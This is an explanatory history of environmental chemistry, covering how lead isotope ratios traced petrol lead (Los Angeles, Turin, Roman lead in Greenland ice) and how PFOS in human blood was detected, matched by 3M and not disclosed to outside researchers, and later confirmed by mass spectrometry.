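Old samples show when lead increased, and isotopes can help identify its source because lead ores differ in their ratio of lead-206 to lead-207. Lead-206 comes from uranium-238, which has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, and lead-207 comes from uranium-235, which has a half-life of about 0.7 billion years. Most of the Earth's uranium-235 decayed early, so in recent geological time rocks have gained lead-206 much faster than lead-207. When lead separates from uranium to form an ore, its ratio stops changing. Older ores therefore tend to have lower ratios, although the amount of uranium in the original rock also matters. The lead ore at Broken Hill in Australia is about 1.7 billion years old and has a ratio of about 1.04, while many younger ores are near 1.2. Smelting and burning hardly affect the ratio.

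If a sample contains lead from two sources, A and B, its ratio lies between theirs:

R(sample) = f × R(A) + (1 − f) × R(B)

Solving for f, the share from source A, gives

f = (R(sample) − R(B)) / (R(A) − R(B))

Strictly, f is A's share of the lead-207 atoms. Lead-207 makes up a similar fraction of most ordinary lead, so f is close to A's share of all the lead.

In 1965 Chow and M. S. Johnstone reported that lead in Los Angeles air had nearly the same isotope ratios as lead in local petrol. According to Caltech's summary, lead in snow from a remote slope of Mount Lassen, in northern California, also matched, but prehistoric lead from the nearby sea floor did not. Murozumi and Patterson list the ratios for the American West Coast. The last column below shows the result of applying the equation to these ratios, with petrol as source A and the old sediment as source B.

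| Sample | Lead-206/lead-207 | Share from petrol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Petrol | 1.145 | 100% |
| Snow | 1.144 | 102% |
| Air | 1.154 | 83% |
| Seawater | 1.161 | 69% |
| Prehistoric sediment | 1.197 | 0% |

For air, the calculation is (1.154 − 1.197) / (1.145 − 1.197) = 0.83. The result for snow, 102%, is impossible and shows that the ratios are not exact. An error of 0.005 in the sample's ratio would change the share by about ten percentage points. The calculation also assumes that there were only two sources, but smelters and coal also released lead.

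### The Turin experiment

A match between air and petrol could still be a coincidence if another source used similar ore. In the 1970s the European Commission's research centre at Ispra and the Italian energy company ENI tested the link by changing the lead in petrol. From 1975, suppliers in the region around Turin switched to additives made with Broken Hill lead. The ratio in petrol fell from about 1.186 to 1.060, and the researchers followed the change into air and blood.

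Lead in Turin's air changed almost as much as the petrol, which meant that nearly 90% of it came from cars. The ratio in the blood of Turin's residents fell by about 0.03. If the other sources stayed the same, petrol's share of the lead in blood was the change in blood divided by the change in petrol:

0.03 / 0.126 = 24%

In the countryside the share was about half that. Both figures are probably underestimates. Bones store lead for decades and slowly release it, so some of the lead in people's blood still came from petrol burned before the switch. Residents also ate food from other regions, where petrol had the old ratio. Even so, a quarter is less than Patterson's estimate that about half the lead people absorbed in American cities came from the air.

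Removing lead from petrol later provided a much larger test. Tilton reports that by 1991 the lead in Greenland snow had fallen to less than a seventh of its 1971 level. According to the Natural History Museum (2016), natural sources now supply up to 30–50% of the lead in parts of the Atlantic's surface water. For much of the twentieth century, industrial lead had made the natural share hard to detect.

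### When the isotopes are ambiguous

Different mixtures of lead can have the same isotope ratio. Murozumi and Patterson measured a ratio of 1.177 in Greenland snow and suggested that the lead came from a mixture of petrol from the American East Coast (1.186) and West Coast (1.145). About 78% East Coast and 22% West Coast lead would give that result. A mixture of 62% natural lead and 38% West Coast petrol lead would also give it, if the natural lead resembled the Pacific sediment. The amount of lead in the snow distinguishes the two mixtures, because natural dust could supply only a tiny fraction of it. Measuring lead-208 as well helps to separate three sources, provided that their ratios differ enough.

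The isotope ratio of a source can also change when manufacturers buy lead from different mines. From the late 1960s American companies used more lead from Missouri, which has an unusually high ratio, and the ratio in American petrol rose. Researchers therefore need petrol samples from the place and years they are studying. Soil near roads still contains lead from old paint and several decades of petrol, and wind can lift it back into the air. Isotopes may link that dust to an ore, but they can't show when the lead first entered the environment.

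### Looking for Roman lead in the ice

Murozumi and colleagues also proposed looking for much older pollution from the Romans, who smelted huge amounts of lead to extract its silver. The chemists estimated that Roman lead production had been about as high as production in 1750, and expected about 12 ppt of lead in Greenland snow from Roman times. Testing this would require a shaft 300 metres deep, about $200,000 and a reduction in contamination from 0.15 to 0.01 micrograms per sample.

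Chemists eventually found the Roman lead in drilled ice cores. In 1994 a French-led group that included Boutron and Patterson reported that levels had reached about four times the natural background, or roughly 2 ppt. This increase was much smaller than the 1960s estimate. Later isotope measurements linked much of the lead to mines in southern Spain. In 2018 Joseph McConnell of the Desert Research Institute and colleagues published a continuous record from 1100 BC to AD 800, made by melting a core steadily from one end. The record showed that lead emissions rose with Roman mining and fell during wars and plagues.

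In 2025 McConnell's group used Arctic ice cores and a model of the winds to estimate how much lead people in the Roman Empire had breathed. They calculated that air pollution had raised children's blood lead by about 24 ppb, a tenth of the American average in the 1960s, and lowered average IQ by 2.5 to 3 points. The health estimates are much less certain than the ice measurements because the researchers had to assume where the smelters were and apply relationships between lead in air, lead in blood and IQ from modern studies to people who had lived 2,000 years earlier.

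## How organic fluorine was found in blood before mass spectrometry

Donald Taves found the first evidence of PFAS in the general population's blood at the University of Rochester in the 1960s. He was arguing with two other scientists about fluoridated drinking water at the time, not looking for industrial chemicals. The evidence came from burning serum to ash and measuring the fluoride, and later from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which identifies compounds by how their atomic nuclei respond to radio waves in a magnetic field. People often date the discovery about thirty years later, to the late 1990s, when chemists began measuring PFAS in the general population's blood with tandem mass spectrometry.

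### Two measurements of the same serum

Taves had trained as a doctor and wanted to study how fluoride, the ion that many towns add to water to protect teeth, affects people with kidney disease, so he needed to measure it in serum. Wallace Armstrong and Leon Singer at the University of Minnesota, the senior figures in the field, had found no difference in serum fluoride between people in fluoridated and unfluoridated cities and concluded that the body holds its fluoride level steady. In Travis (2024), *The Discovery and Analysis of PFAS*, Taves recalls being worried by this, because people who swallow more fluoride ought to have more of it in their blood.

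In 1966 Taves reported in *Nature* that the accepted figure for fluoride in serum was up to ten times too high. Part of his case came from Singer and Armstrong's own data on radioactive fluorine-18. The kidneys treat radioactive and ordinary fluoride ions alike, so the ratio of the concentration in urine to that in serum should be the same for both. As an invented example, suppose that radioactive fluoride is 50 times as concentrated in urine as in serum, and that the urine contains 50 micromoles of ordinary fluoride per litre (50 micromolar). The serum should then contain 1 micromolar. If a chemist reports 7.5, the ratio for ordinary fluoride is only about 7, and one of the measurements must be wrong. In the real data the two ratios differed at least fivefold. Chemists could measure fluoride in urine fairly easily, so Taves attributed the discrepancy to the serum figure.

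By 1968 the dispute was between his value of 1 micromolar, or 19 ppb, and Singer and Armstrong's 7.5 micromolar, or about 140 ppb.

Singer and Armstrong had two methods for measuring fluoride. In the older one, they burned the sample to ash with magnesium oxide, distilled the fluoride out of the ash with acid, and measured how much it faded a dye. The newer one skipped the burning and let the fluoride diffuse out of the acidified sample into a trap. In 1967 they replied to Taves that the two methods agreed for urine, cattle plasma, tooth dentine, liver and muscle, and gave similar results for human plasma. They thought each method supported the other because the two worked on different principles.

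This was a sensible argument, but both methods gave high readings for human plasma, for unrelated reasons. Ashing released fluorine that nobody knew was there, while diffusion let other substances into the trap, where they registered as fluoride. Taves had been visiting Singer's laboratory a few years earlier when a technician reported that diffusion was still giving lower results than the older methods. Singer responded by letting the samples diffuse for longer. Taves thought Singer should have checked whether all the fluoride had already come across, since anything that arrived afterwards was contamination. The agreement on cattle plasma could not reveal the problem with ashing, because cattle have almost none of the hidden fluorine.

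### What the ashing released

Taves could fault the diffusion method, but not the ashing. In March 1968 he proposed that both figures were right and that the mistake lay in an assumption both sides had shared, that serum contains only one form of fluorine. If some of it was bound to carbon, a method without ashing would miss that part and a method with ashing would count it. He ashed serum himself and got results in good agreement with Singer and Armstrong's. The bound fluorine, which chemists call organic fluorine, is then the difference between the two measurements:

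7.5 − 1 = 6.5 micromolar, or 87% of the total

That November, Taves reported that 80–90% of the fluoride from a serum sample appeared only after ashing.

He ruled out a fault in the final measurement by using two methods, which agreed closely. One used a dye that fluoresces when bound to thorium. The other used a fluoride electrode, which had been on sale since 1966. The electrode's crystal conducts fluoride ions, and the voltage across it changes by about 59 millivolts for every tenfold change in their concentration. Fluorine bound to carbon does not affect the electrode.

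A 1950 experiment helped to show what kind of substance this was. Three researchers had distilled fluoride from blood before ashing the distillate, the reverse of Singer and Armstrong's order, and had found only the low value. The unknown substance must have stayed in the still without evaporating or breaking up. Taves inferred that it was a large, stable molecule and wrote that the findings were consistent with a fluorocarbon.

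Radioactive fluoride gave further evidence that most of the fluorine was bonded to carbon. Only about a tenth of the fluorine that Singer and Armstrong had reported mixed with the radioactive fluoride, and fluorine bonded to carbon doesn't exchange with free fluoride ions.

Taves then separated serum in an electric field. The organic fluorine travelled with albumin, the most abundant protein in blood, while the free fluoride travelled separately. The serum, which he described as coming from a "normal human", was his own. By 1980 his former opponent agreed with him. Ophaug and Singer (1980), in *Metabolic Handling of Perfluorooctanoic Acid in Rats*, call the existence of two forms of fluorine in serum "generally accepted" and credit Taves with the observation behind it.

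### 106 people in five cities

Taves could not tell from his own blood how common the substance was, so he gave the problem to his doctoral student Warren Guy. In 1975, Taves and Guy, with Wallace Brey, an NMR specialist at the University of Florida, presented results from 106 blood donors in New York State and Texas. They published their paper in 1976.

Guy, Taves and Brey measured each plasma sample with and without ashing. They burned 3 millilitres at 600°C, acidified the ash in a covered dish, and added a silicon compound that carries fluoride off as a vapour. A small alkaline pool in the middle of the dish caught the vapour. After at least six hours they dried the pool, dissolved the residue in 10 microlitres of liquid and placed the drop on an upturned electrode. The fluoride in the drop was about 300 times as concentrated as in the plasma. They also diffused samples of one plasma for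 up to 158 hours and saw no upward drift in the measured fluoride. Taves thought Singer should have made this check.

| City | Fluoride in water (ppm) | Free fluoride in plasma (micromolar) | Organic fluorine in plasma (micromolar) | Donors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albany, New York | 0.1 or less | 0.38 | 1.2 | 30 |
| Rochester, New York | 1.0 | 0.89 | 1.6 | 30 |
| Corpus Christi, Texas | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 12 |
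| Hillsboro, Texas | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Andrews, Texas | 5.6 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 30 |

Free fluoride in blood rose with the fluoride in drinking water, as Taves had expected in 1960. Organic fluorine did not, and it was lowest in the city whose water had by far the most fluoride. So the body was not making organic fluorine in proportion to the fluoride in the water. Singer and Armstrong had counted the two forms together, and the larger amount of organic fluorine hid the rise in free fluoride.

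Organic fluorine was measurable in 104 of the 106 donors. The other two lived in Andrews and had more than 7 micromolar of free fluoride, so their organic fluorine had to be calculated as a small difference between two large numbers. The plastic blood bags could account for no more than 5% of the organic fluorine.

One older result was hard to reconcile with an industrial source. In 1960 Singer and Armstrong had reported an average of 8.8 micromolar fluorine in ashed plasma, which implies more than 7 micromolar of organic fluorine, about five times the 1975 average of 1.35. Yet industrial production of fluorinated compounds increased over those years. Guy and his colleagues suggested that the level might have fallen, or that the methods or the people sampled were different.

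Incomplete ashing is another possibility. When they ashed pure PFOA, they recovered only 21% of its fluorine. If ashing recovered the same share of all the organic fluorine in plasma, the true average would be 1.35 / 0.21 = 6.4 micromolar, close to the 1960 figure. But 3M later burned Red Cross plasma by a method meant for compounds that resist decomposition, and got results comparable to published ones. If those published results were Guy and Taves's, ashing can't have missed most of the fluorine.

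### Twenty litres of plasma

Ashing measures how much organic fluorine a sample contains but destroys the molecule. To identify the molecule, the group had to extract it intact. NMR at the time needed a lot of material, so they started with 20 litres of pooled plasma, in four batches of 5 litres, each from 25 to 30 people.

The researchers first soaked the plasma in water inside cellulose tubing, which let free fluoride and other small molecules escape but kept in the proteins and anything bound to them. They then freeze-dried the plasma and extracted the fluorine compounds with methanol. Two chromatography columns separated these compounds from fats and other material. The second column gave one dominant peak in every batch of human plasma, but no peak at that position in cattle plasma, which served as the blank. The peak contained about a third of the human plasma's organic fluorine. Another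 third was in other fractions, and the rest was lost, probably by sticking to container walls.

The researchers had used up much of the first two batches on other tests, so the final sample contained 3.3 micromoles of organic fluorine, or about 60 micrograms. Brey's spectrometer added together at least 15,000 scans per run to produce a readable signal. With 2.5 seconds between pulses, each run took more than ten hours.

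### The peak at −114.3

A fluorine nucleus behaves like a tiny magnet. In a strong magnetic field it absorbs radio waves at a frequency that depends slightly on the atoms around it, so fluorine at the end of a carbon chain gives a different peak from fluorine in the middle. Chemists state a peak's position, called the chemical shift, as its difference in frequency from a reference compound's peak, in parts per million. These ppm are not a measure of concentration. Brey's reference compound was CFCl3, also called CFC-11, which Lovelock had been measuring in the air.

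The spectrum of the plasma compound looked much like that of PFOA, the only pure compound whose shifts the paper lists for comparison.

| Fluorine atoms | Plasma compound (ppm) | PFOA (ppm) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CF3 at the end of the chain | −81.0 | −82.6 | 1.6 |
| CF2 next to that end | −126.0 | −127.6 | 1.6 |
| CF2 in the middle, first peak | −120.3 | −123.1 | 2.8 |
| CF2 in the middle, second peak | −121.5 | −124.2 | 2.7 |
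| CF2 next to the functional group | −114.3 | −120.2 | 5.9 |

Four of the five differences were around 2 ppm. The group ignored these because the reference compound was not in the same solution as the sample, which can move every peak by a similar amount. The fifth difference, at the carbon beside the functional group (the cluster of atoms at the other end of the molecule), was too large to ignore. In PFOA, that group is a carboxylic acid, COOH. The plasma compound evidently had a PFOA-like chain with a different functional group.

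The distance between two peaks in the same spectrum supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on the reference. The peak beside the functional group is 6.0 ppm from the first mid-chain peak in the plasma compound and 2.9 ppm from it in PFOA.

Guy, Taves and Brey thought an amide or an ester of PFOA could explain the discrepancy, "or possibly" a sulfonic acid. When they presented the work, an audience member pointed out that methanol reacts quickly with fluorinated acids, so the purification might have turned PFOA into its methyl ester. Guy agreed that the spectrum was consistent with that. The right answer was the sulfonic acid, PFOS, which has the same kind of chain as PFOA with a sulfonic acid group (SO3H) at the end.

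Several smaller peaks suggested that some of the molecules had branched chains, which was a clue to their source. 3M's manufacturing process passes an electric current through an organic compound in liquid hydrogen fluoride, producing a mixture of straight and branched chains.

### The calls to 3M

Before the presentation in Chicago in late August 1975, Guy telephoned 3M to ask where such a compound might come from. G. H. Crawford of 3M's photographic products division took one of the calls. His memo, *Fluorocarbons in Human Blood Plasma* (Crawford, 1975), lists the sources Guy had in mind. The body might be making the compound from fluoride, or the compound might come from aerosol propellants, Teflon pans, or fabrics treated with Scotchgard, 3M's stain repellent. Guy and Taves had already boiled water in Teflon cookware and found nothing.

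Crawford wrote, "We plead ignorance." The 3M staff told Guy that Scotchgard was a polymer, not a fluorinated acid, and suggested testing plasma from New Guinea, where people used little Teflon or Scotchgard. Among themselves, they considered one possible source, the PFOA salt that 3M sold to DuPont for making Teflon, some of which might remain in the pans. Crawford thought this was far-fetched and added that nobody had suggested it to Guy. The memo also recommends putting 3M's NMR chemist in touch with Brey to "keep scientists talking to scientists".

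Guy reached J. D. LaZerte of the commercial chemicals division a few days later and asked whether Scotchgard could explain residues in 98 of 100 people. According to *Telephone Call from Dr. Warren S. Guy* (LaZerte, 1975), LaZerte replied that Scotchgard contained nothing likely to produce perfluorocarboxylic acids. Even if that was correct, it didn't help Guy, who was asking about the wrong kind of acid. LaZerte confirmed that 3M made PFOA, but when Guy asked what else was in the product line, LaZerte called the products proprietary and referred him to a textbook, which Guy had already read and found too general. LaZerte twice warned him not to speculate.

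### The match that 3M kept to itself

An employee 3M sent to the Chicago talk came back with a copy of the spectrum. In September the commercial chemicals division began submitting ten of its own compounds for NMR analysis. They included PFOS, the methyl ester of PFOA, and an amide, so 3M could test each of the explanations in Guy's paper. Guy, who knew nothing of this, posted the paper to 3M on 16 October with a letter, Guy (1975), asking for ideas on how to better characterise the compounds it described.

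The chemist Richard Newmark ran the comparison. In *Fluorine-19 NMR of ten samples* (1975), he reports that PFOS "resembled most closely" the spectrum Guy had shown. The wording is stronger in 3M's *Chronology*, a confidential document covering the two years to August 1977, where the entry for 6 November 1975 records that the spectrum of PFOS or its salts "matches" Guy and Taves's.

Newmark's wording is more exact, since the best fit among ten candidates could still be the wrong compound. But PFOS fit well where PFOA had fit badly. According to Travis, PFOS gave a peak at −114.2 ppm, close to the peak at −114.3 ppm that had puzzled the academics. The agreement to 0.1 ppm may be partly luck, since the reference alone could shift a peak by more than that, but Travis accepts the identification.

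Six weeks after the match, three 3M employees visited Guy and Taves in Rochester. According to *Organic Fluorine Compounds in Blood*, a shorter 3M chronology, the company proposed to try to isolate and identify the compounds in human blood, and the two men agreed. Travis writes that nobody told them about Newmark's result. In September 1976 3M called Taves to say that it had analysed pooled Red Cross plasma and found organic fluorine at levels comparable to published ones, but had not yet begun to isolate the compounds. All of that may have been true, but three days earlier the company had identified PFOS in mice fed one of its products. According to Travis, Taves later recalled that 3M's staff checked in with him periodically to find out what he had learned, but did not tell him about their own work.

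Guy continued to misidentify the compound. In February 1977 he announced that PFOA made up at least a third of the organic fluorine in pooled plasma, and in 1979 he still thought the main compound was probably a PFOA derivative. 3M's chronology records the 1977 announcement, so the company knew what he was telling other scientists.

Guy and Taves may not have been able to correct the mistake alone. They had thought of a sulfonic acid, but to test the idea they needed a pure sample of the right one and a reason to try it before dozens of others. 3M was almost certainly the only manufacturer of PFOS and knew which products contained related compounds. Taves had asked to see 3M's petition to the Food and Drug Administration about one of these products, a paper treatment, and got what the chronology calls "an unqualified no".

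3M also had samples that contained much more organic fluorine. In February 1976 its chemists finished a method for measuring organic fluorine in blood at parts-per-billion levels, by burning the sample in a very hot flame, and they began testing employees. Some employees at the Chemolite plant had up to 1,000 times the normal level. At that concentration, 20 millilitres of plasma holds as much organic fluorine as the 20 litres that Guy had to purify. That year 3M identified PFOA in the blood of a Chemolite supervisor and PFOS in the blood of an operator at its plant in Decatur, Alabama.

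3M's chemists published some of their methods. In 1978 Jon Belisle and Donald Hagen described burning samples in a sealed, oxygen-filled vessel, which recovered about 95% of the fluorine in PFOA added to blood. In 1980 they published a way to measure PFOA itself by converting it into a volatile ester and running it through a gas chromatograph with an electron capture detector, with a detection limit of 15 ppb in plasma. The conversion didn't work for PFOS, so an outside laboratory using the method would not have found the compound that 3M had matched five years earlier.

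DuPont also had the academics' paper. In an internal DuPont memo, *Meeting with 3M May 30*, Morrow (1978) circulated it before a meeting between the two companies and drew attention to the discussion of environmental sources. The paper attracted little notice outside the industry. A 2020 review, *PFAS Environmental Pollution and Antioxidant Responses*, reports that Taves's early work "had little resonance".

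### What 3M said in public

In 1981 Belisle published measurements of serum from a rural district of China where 3M's products were unlikely to be found. He concluded that more than 98% of people have both forms of fluorine in their blood, but that there was "as yet" no conclusive evidence that the organic form came mainly from industry. The organic fluorine in the Chinese samples could have come from a natural source or from pollution that had spread very widely. Newmark's match made the second explanation more likely, because PFOS is an industrial product.

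3M announced in May 2000 that it would stop making PFOS and related compounds, a decision it describes as voluntary. The company said then that it had long known about the chemicals in its workers, but that finding them in blood banks was "a complete surprise". In a 2022 court filing, *Motion to Compel*, lawyers for people suing 3M say the company credited the discovery to recent advances in analytical techniques, and they accuse it of hiding the truth for more than 20 years.

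3M's medical director, Larry Zobel, told Mother Jones in *Coming Clean* (2001) that nobody had ever linked the amounts found in humans or animals to any harm. The company had examined its exposed Chemolite workers in 1976 and 1977 and found no abnormality it could attribute to the chemicals. But according to the same article, it had also told the Environmental Protection Agency that an unusually high number of Decatur workers had died of bladder cancer.

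3M's claim of surprise is hard to reconcile with its own chronology, which includes both the PFOS match and the Red Cross plasma. The people who spoke for the company in 2000 may not have known about work done 25 years earlier. The 1976 method also measured only total organic fluorine, and the match identified PFOS in a pooled sample without showing how much any one person carried. 3M had no such figures for the general population until after 1997. ProPublica's 2024 article about the 3M chemist Kris Hansen recounts that her boss asked her in 1997 to test human blood for contamination.

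## How tandem mass spectrometry identified the compounds in blood

In 1997, 3M assigned Kris Hansen, who had worked there for about a year, to find out whether another laboratory had made a mistake. That laboratory was measuring PFOS in the blood of 3M's factory workers. For comparison, it had tested blood from the American Red Cross, which should not have contained any PFOS, but according to ProPublica it kept finding a contaminant there. Hansen's first tests suggested that the contaminant was PFOS, and adding liquid chromatography left little doubt.

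3M's *Perfluorooctane Sulfonate* (1999), a summary of the company's data, explains that its instruments had only recently become sensitive enough for this work. Early methods for measuring organic fluorine took hours per sample, and a faster one from the late 1970s worked only above about 500 ppb, which was good enough for exposed workers. In 1992 3M began testing workers' blood by mass spectrometry, and by 1997 it could detect PFOS down to about 50 ppb. That was still above the average in the general population, which turned out to be about 30 ppb.

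### From serum to a fragment of mass 99

PFOS is a negative ion in serum, so it tends to stay in the watery part of a mixture. Hansen and colleagues drew it out with tetrabutylammonium, a positive ion with four hydrocarbon chains. The two ions pair up and their charges cancel, so the pair dissolves in an organic solvent. After evaporating the solvent, the chemists dissolved the residue in 500 microlitres of methanol and injected 10 microlitres of that. For half a millilitre of serum with 30 ppb of PFOS (about 30 nanograms per millilitre), the amount injected is

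30 × 0.5 × 10/500 = 0.3 nanograms

Guy had needed 20 litres of plasma for his NMR spectrum, 40,000 times as much as Hansen's half millilitre.

The liquid chromatography column was five centimetres long, and the solvent passing through it rose from 45% to 90% methanol. The fluorinated tail of PFOS sticks to the column's lining until the solvent contains enough methanol to carry it off, while many other substances leave earlier.

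The next step, electrospray, turns the dissolved compounds into ions in a gas. The liquid leaves through a fine tube at 1,600 to 3,200 volts and breaks into a mist of charged droplets. As the droplets evaporate, they release ions, and the instrument collects the negative ones. This method suits PFOS well because PFOS already has a negative charge and doesn't need to vaporise.

A mass filter then selects the PFOS ion, which has a mass of 499 from eight carbon atoms (96), 17 fluorines (323), one sulfur (32) and three oxygens (48). The selected ions collide with a gas and break apart.

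The fragment of mass 80 is one sulfur atom with three oxygens, which many compounds with a sulfonic acid group can produce. The fragment of mass 99 is the same group with a fluorine atom attached, so a molecule without fluorine can't produce it. Hansen and colleagues could therefore avoid the unidentified substance in animal tissue by measuring the fragment at 99 instead of the stronger signal at 80. Chemists later traced interference of this kind to taurodeoxycholic acid, a bile acid that has a sulfonic acid group and nearly the same mass as PFOS but contains no fluorine.

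The team could not be as strict with every compound. These are the masses it used, with the detection limits in serum that Hansen and colleagues calculated:

| Compound | Ion selected | Fragment measured | Detection limit (ppb) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PFOS | 499 | 99 | 1.7 |
| PFOA | 413 | 169 | 1.0 |
| PFHxS (a six-carbon relative of PFOS) | 399 | 80 | 2.0 |
| PFOSA (a compound related to PFOS) | 498 | 78 | 1.5 |

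The PFHxS measurement was the least reliable because it depended on the fragment at 80, which other compounds can also produce. In 2009 chemists at the University of Alberta showed that a natural steroid in human serum can give the same signals as PFHxS, at 399 and 80. A laboratory that doesn't separate the steroid from PFHxS in the column will report too much PFHxS.

### Four compounds in 65 sera

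Hansen's team bought 65 human serum samples from biological supply companies. In the team's 2001 paper, PFOS averaged 28.4 ppb and ranged from 6.7 to 81.5 ppb, according to the Danish EPA's *Survey and environmental/health assessment of fluorinated substances in impregnated consumer products*. The team could quantify PFOA and PFHxS in half the samples, and PFOSA in only one.

An earlier draft of the paper gives an average PFOS level of 33 ppb and reports PFOA in all 65 samples and PFHxS in all but one. The published version probably used a stricter threshold, since chemists can often detect a compound at levels too low to measure reliably.

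The draft compares these results with the organic fluorine that Guy and Taves had measured in the 1970s. Fluorine makes up 65% of the weight of PFOS, so an average of 33 ppb of PFOS contains

33 × 0.65 = 21.5, or about 22 ppb of fluorine

The other three compounds bring the total to 31 ppb, compared with Guy and Taves's average of about 26 ppb. The four compounds therefore appeared to account for everything Guy and Taves had measured, with PFOS alone making up about 70% of the 31 ppb. If the draft values for the other three did not change, the published PFOS average would lower the total to about 28 ppb, which is closer still. Hansen and colleagues also describe the agreement as close in the published abstract.

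The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the measurements came from different people, more than 20 years apart. The newer results were accurate only to within 30%, so several ppb of unidentified fluorine could have gone unnoticed. The agreement also depends on which older study is used for comparison. 3M's 1999 summary lists six American studies of organic fluorine, with averages from 20 to 45 ppb. The four compounds would account for only about two-thirds of the highest average. Resolving this would require measuring the four compounds and organic fluorine in the same samples, as the team recommended.

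The results established that PFOS was the main compound. 3M concluded in the summary that Guy and Taves had probably misidentified it as PFOA. According to a footnote, the company's own laboratory had measured PFOS in the serum of five Decatur plant workers in 1979 and found that it made up between 55% and 80% of the organic fluorine.

### Looking for blood without PFOS

Finding PFOS in every sample was alarming, but it could also have meant that the laboratory was contaminated. One of Hansen's superiors suggested that her instrument was dirty, so she cleaned it and then the whole laboratory. Another had her keep testing the syringes, bags and tubes. Her team ordered fresh blood from every company that supplied 3M. In late 1997 she repeated the tests at the offices of the instrument's manufacturer and still got the same results.

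Some of the evidence against contamination came from the shape of the signal. The straight and branched forms of PFOS appear as two neighbouring peaks. Branched molecules made up about 22% of the PFOS in the laboratory's own standard. 3M's *Analytical Reports of Data for Fluorochemical Analysis in Human Sera* (1998), a collection of Hansen's results, gives 34% for 31 people sampled that year and 41% for 55 people from around the United States. If stray standard had got into the samples, the proportions should have been closer to 22%.

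Hansen's team could not find human serum without PFOS, so in 1998 it extracted the PFOS from pooled human serum and used what remained to prepare calibration standards. For the later paper, it used rabbit serum as the blank. Animal serum wasn't necessarily clean either, since the team also found PFOS in chickens, cows, pigs and some rabbits. The 3M epidemiologist Geary Olsen once asked Hansen to test some vials without telling her what they were, and after she found PFOS, he said the blood had come from his horse.

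The rabbit serum in the paper tested clean, as did purified water. Chemists still have trouble finding a suitable human blank. *Perfluorinated compounds in adults and their association with fasting glucose* lists calf serum, a cattle protein and artificial spinal fluid among the substitutes used in earlier studies.

Hansen reasoned that a single human sample without PFOS would make the others more convincing, so she looked for people unlikely to have used 3M's products. In March 1998 her team received 12 small samples collected in rural northern China in the 1980s and 1990s. The team combined some of them to get enough serum, which left nine results. Six were below the detection limit of 1 ppb, and the other three were between 1 and 5 ppb.

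The team tested the Chinese samples in the same run as five American samples from the 1960s, which averaged 33 ppb. If the laboratory had been adding a steady amount of PFOS to every sample, it would have shown up in the Chinese samples too, but their readings were so low that such contamination could explain at most about 1 ppb of the 33. The team could not rule out contamination during collection or storage, but the American blood came from many suppliers and several decades, so a shared source at that stage was unlikely.

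The Chinese results also complicated Belisle's 1981 finding of about 11 ppb of organic fluorine in rural Chinese serum. Even 5 ppb of PFOS contains only about 3 ppb of fluorine, so PFOS could not explain most of that figure unless Belisle's donors had been more exposed.

ProPublica reports that blood collected before 3M created PFOS tested negative. The laboratory reports include ten historic samples from the University of Minnesota, all below 1 ppb, but do not give their dates. They also describe a blind test of 15 samples from donors whose blood the laboratory had already measured. The new results were within 11% of the old ones, so the differences between donors were real.

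The results from Swedish blood were less clear. According to ProPublica, the blood dated from 1957 and 1971, and all 20 samples contained less than 5 ppb. The older group averaged 2.0 ppb and the newer group 1.3 ppb, but serum blanks in the same run read 0.4 to 0.5 ppb. Because the readings were so close to the blanks, the difference is weak evidence about whether exposure in Sweden had changed.

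Studies of rats helped explain how PFOS reached people. Rats that ate more fish meal tended to have more PFOS in their bodies, which suggested that it was moving through the food chain. The level rose with age in males but sometimes fell in females, because mothers were passing PFOS to their pups. A further study found that ingredients of Scotchgard and of Scotchban, a coating for food packaging, broke down into PFOS in rats' bodies, so Guy had good reason to ask 3M about Scotchgard in 1975.

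### What 3M told the government

Hansen's managers were right to ask about contamination, but some people at 3M already had good evidence that her result was correct. Johnson, the boss who gave her the assignment, later told ProPublica that he had himself found PFOS in a blood bank sample in the 1970s. He had not told Hansen, but he said "it was time" and expected her to find the chemical and document it thoroughly.

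US law requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency about evidence that a product presents a substantial risk. 3M (1998) notified the agency on 15 May 1998 that it had found 9 to 56 ppb of PFOS in pooled serum from different parts of the country. Samples from 1969 and 1976 had averaged 28 and 33 ppb. 3M argued that this was not evidence of a substantial risk, because its workers had levels in the parts per million without apparent harm. Kehoe had defended lead with the same kind of evidence, but a study of adults healthy enough to work in a factory can miss effects on children or sick people.

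The letter also acknowledges that the presence of organic fluorochemicals in the general population's blood "has been known dating back to the 1970's". That makes the "complete surprise" of May 2000 even harder to accept, although the surprise was about PFOS and the letter describes earlier knowledge of organic fluorine in general.

ProPublica says that the letter did not mention 3M's animal research from the 1970s. In one of those experiments, a daily dose of 4.5 milligrams of PFOS per kilogram of body weight killed a monkey within weeks. A footnote in the letter does refer to animal toxicology data that 3M had submitted before, but it gives no results, so a reader at the agency would have had to look them up in the old files.

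In early 1999 Hansen presented her findings to 3M's chief executive and other senior managers. She recalls that they asked who had told her to do the research and whom she had informed. Afterwards her boss told her she could do only the experiments a supervisor requested, and that another scientist would lead the PFOS work. That year 3M also told the EPA about 14 other fluorochemicals her team had found in human blood.

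When 3M (2000) announced the phase-out on 16 May, it said the products made up about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, or roughly $320 million. The EPA (2000) also called the decision voluntary, but said it followed negotiations with the company. In 2006, 3M paid a $1.5 million penalty, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle the agency's claims that it had repeatedly failed to report the compounds' harms promptly.

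### Wildlife and national surveys

Scientists outside 3M could now look for PFOS. In 2001 John Giesy and Kurunthachalam Kannan of Michigan State University published the first worldwide survey of PFOS in wildlife. They found it in fish, birds and marine mammals from places as far apart as the Great Lakes, the Mediterranean and the Arctic. Animals near industrial regions had more of it than those in remote seas, and predators such as mink and bald eagles had more than their prey. The pattern fitted a compound that spreads widely and builds up along the food chain, as Hansen's findings in rats had suggested.

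Early measurements in people came from blood donors, who may differ from everyone else. The national health survey run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was a better source because it takes blood from a representative sample. Calafat, Kuklenyik and colleagues looked for 11 compounds in 1,562 people sampled in 1999 and 2000. *Polyfluoroalkyl Chemicals in the U.S. Population* reported on 12 compounds in 2,094 people sampled in 2003 and 2004. More than 98% of the second group had PFOS, PFOA, PFHxS and PFNA (a nine-carbon relative of PFOA) in their blood.

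The CDC's chemists correct for losses with a form of isotope dilution. They add versions of the compounds that contain heavier isotopes, as *Temporal Trend of Serum Perfluorooctanoic Acid and Perfluorooctane Sulfonic Acid* describes.

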